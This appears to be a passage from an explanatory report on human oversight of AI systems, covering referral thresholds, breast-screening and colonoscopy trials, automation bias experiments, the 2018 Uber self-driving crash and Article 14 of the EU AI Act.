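Referring the first 1,500 cases removes more than half of the wrong outcomes, but referring another 2,500 removes only 32 more. Reviewing everything is worse than stopping at 99%, because the reviewer would correct 40 errors among the 6,000 most confident answers but introduce 119 new ones.

These results are somewhat optimistic because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so the reviewer may catch fewer than 80% of the errors in them. Referral also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which is only partly true of agents in the Princeton tests.

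Nobody reviews the cases in which the model is confident, so its confident errors go uncorrected. There are 50 of these even when everything works as planned. If a new scanner causes 200 more errors at 99.5% confidence, wrong outcomes almost double, from 211 to 411, while the referral queue looks the same. An operator can detect this by having people check a random sample of unreferred cases. In a sample of 300, the reviewer would normally find about two errors, but about ten with the new scanner.

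Human reviewers can't correct a model's errors in cases they never see, which could happen in breast screening. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of an AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If radiologists had read only the images with the highest score, they would have missed the other 6.5% of detected cancers.

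A threshold can also stop working when the system is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography software, which researchers first tested on 115,973 old NHS mammograms. When they then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold.

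### Two large studies of breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from mammography. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every image, although very few of the images show cancer.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the areas that the software had marked as suspicious.

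The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening would be of little use if the new procedure missed others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and Sánchez gives the detection rates and workload.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
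|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the procedure met this criterion, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The trial also didn't measure deaths or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

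PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled 57% of the examinations as normal and provided a "safety net" for a small number of highly suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the images without help, and the software raised an alert only if the radiologist had found nothing. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

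Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests. These figures depend on a statistical adjustment because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination and used it more often for easy cases. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The research team included employees of Vara, which makes the software.

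In PRAIM, the software checked radiologists' assessments after they had already formed an opinion. It showed 2,233 safety-net alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers in the AI group.

Radiologists also read the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had labelled normal. They called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. For each cancer found, 94 women had further tests that turned out to be unnecessary. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

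Dropping this review would save a great deal of work and worry, but the program would miss those 20 cancers. It would also lose its best chance of noticing if the "normal" label became less reliable. Reading a random tenth of these examinations would be a reasonable compromise.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it among 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

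| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment did not test radiologists without suggestions, the ratings had no consequences for patients, and real screening software is wrong much less often. An inexperienced radiologist in this experiment would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if 5% were wrong and the radiologist were just as susceptible to them. This difference partly explains how radiologists can be easily misled in an experiment and still do well with AI in Sweden and Germany.

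Experience protected readers against the AI's false positives in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%.

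Training is a less certain remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes doctors who never saw the bad advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether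 they would have done worse without it.

Developers often add explanations so that users can recognise bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right in 61.7% of cases. With explanations, they were right in 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

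A warning about the particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them information they could not get from ChatGPT's confident wording. It would help less if all the models tended to miss the same errors.

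### Does regular use weaken the reviewer?

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually get worse at the task. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study from four Polish centres, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived, 795 before and 648 after.

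The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 points). Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

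A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
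| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. The Norwegian trial was prospective and followed the same doctors throughout, so it deserves more weight. It doesn't completely rule out a loss, because experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

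If reviewers do lose skill, a test of the model would not reveal it. In the earlier example, a fall in the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 30% would raise wrong outcomes from 2.9% to 5.4% without any change in the software. Hospitals can watch for this by regularly having doctors work without AI and comparing the results.

### Taking over in real time

A reviewer can usually stop and think, but a person supervising a moving car may have only a second or two. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had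 street lighting.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving, and relied on the operator to step in.

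Uber's operator was looking down towards her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. She had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 27 metres before touching the brake. An operator watching the road might therefore have avoided the crash, but one who waited for the software to recognise the emergency could not have reacted in time.

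Operator takeover can also become less effective as the car improves. Suppose that a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and an alert operator catches 90% of them. The operator then misses one mistake every 100,000 miles. Developers improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 50,000 miles. The operator now sees so few mistakes that their attention drifts, and they catch only 40%. They miss one about every 83,000 miles, so the outcome is less reliable even though the car makes a fifth as many dangerous mistakes.

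Designers can avoid depending on constant human attention by having the car stop safely and signal for help, as Waymo's cars do with remote staff. This works only for difficulties the car detects.

### What separates success from failure

Reviewers need enough time for each case. A team with 55 hours a day for 10,000 cases can spend about 20 seconds on each. If it reviews only the 1,500 least certain cases, it can spend more than two minutes on each. Reviewers also divide their time unevenly. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. This is sensible while the label is reliable, but it means they look least carefully at examinations the software has confidently mislabelled as normal.

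Human reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the model. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in a few seconds by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose has to repeat much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. It fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

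The frequency of errors matters because people adapt to it. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day sees five errors a day if the model errs in 5% of cases, but only one in 20 working days if it errs in 0.05%. Rare errors are easy to overlook. When false alarms are frequent, staff learn to ignore the true ones too. Referral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously judge images differently when more of them show cancer. An operator can keep reviewers alert by occasionally inserting known errors, as airport security services do with pictures of fake weapons.

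Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree. The radiologists in PRAIM rejected 52% of the safety-net alerts, so they evidently felt free to do so. An employee whose manager treats every override as a delay will probably approve more wrong outputs. The law can also discourage disagreement. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows bad advice may be liable for the wrong diagnosis, while one who rejects good advice may be liable for ignoring it. Recording the reasons for each decision would protect the doctor and show the hospital where people and software disagree.

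### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
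- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules will apply from the same dates as Article 15.

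Critics object that people can't do what such rules assume. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned about the weaknesses of AI and still followed its errors. The experiment with biased predictions led researchers to conclude that clinicians may not be able to serve as a safeguard against flawed AI. Some failures are also invisible to anyone who handles one case at a time. Doctors who received alerts from Epic's sepsis model could hardly have noticed that it missed two thirds of cases, because they saw no alert for those patients. If people can't catch such errors, a legal duty to oversee AI may mainly determine who gets blamed for them.

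Defenders can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider must do more than put a person in front of a screen. The article mentions automation bias, and the traffic-light trial shows that better design can reduce it. People may also be needed for reasons other than accuracy, because somebody has to answer for a decision to refuse a loan or stop a treatment, and explain it to the person affected.

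This is a fair reading of the text, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. A provider could supply a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a training course without finding out whether users notice the system's mistakes. The critics' evidence is a good reason for regulators to ask providers to measure how often users do.

### Testing the person and the machine together

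Testing the reviewer and the model separately can't establish how reliable the outcome is, because the reviewer's success depends on the mistakes the model makes, and the model's answers influence the reviewer. Testers should validate the whole arrangement, including the screen, the staffing and the procedure for disagreements. Where possible, they should also measure the person alone and the model alone, because otherwise they can't tell whether either is making the result worse.

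The usual arithmetic applies, except that testers count wrong outcomes instead of wrong outputs. Measuring a reviewers' catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 246 model errors. A model that errs in 5% of cases makes that many errors in about 4,900 cases, but one that errs in 0.1% takes about 246,000, so testers may have to insert errors. But reviewers who see an error in every third case will behave differently from those who see one a month, so the result may not carry over to normal work.

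The cases are also not fully independent, because a reviewer's habits affect every case they review. If three radiologists review 3,000 images and one of them accepts almost everything the classifier suggests, the results depend heavily on that one person, however many images the test includes. A hospital should spread the cases across many staff, including those on night shifts, and report how much the results vary between them.

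A trial during routine work avoids most of these problems. The hospital could randomly assign some weeks to the classifier and others to the old procedure, then compare how long patients with a collapsed lung wait for treatment. It should repeat the comparison when the vendor releases a more accurate version, because radiologists may check that version less carefully.
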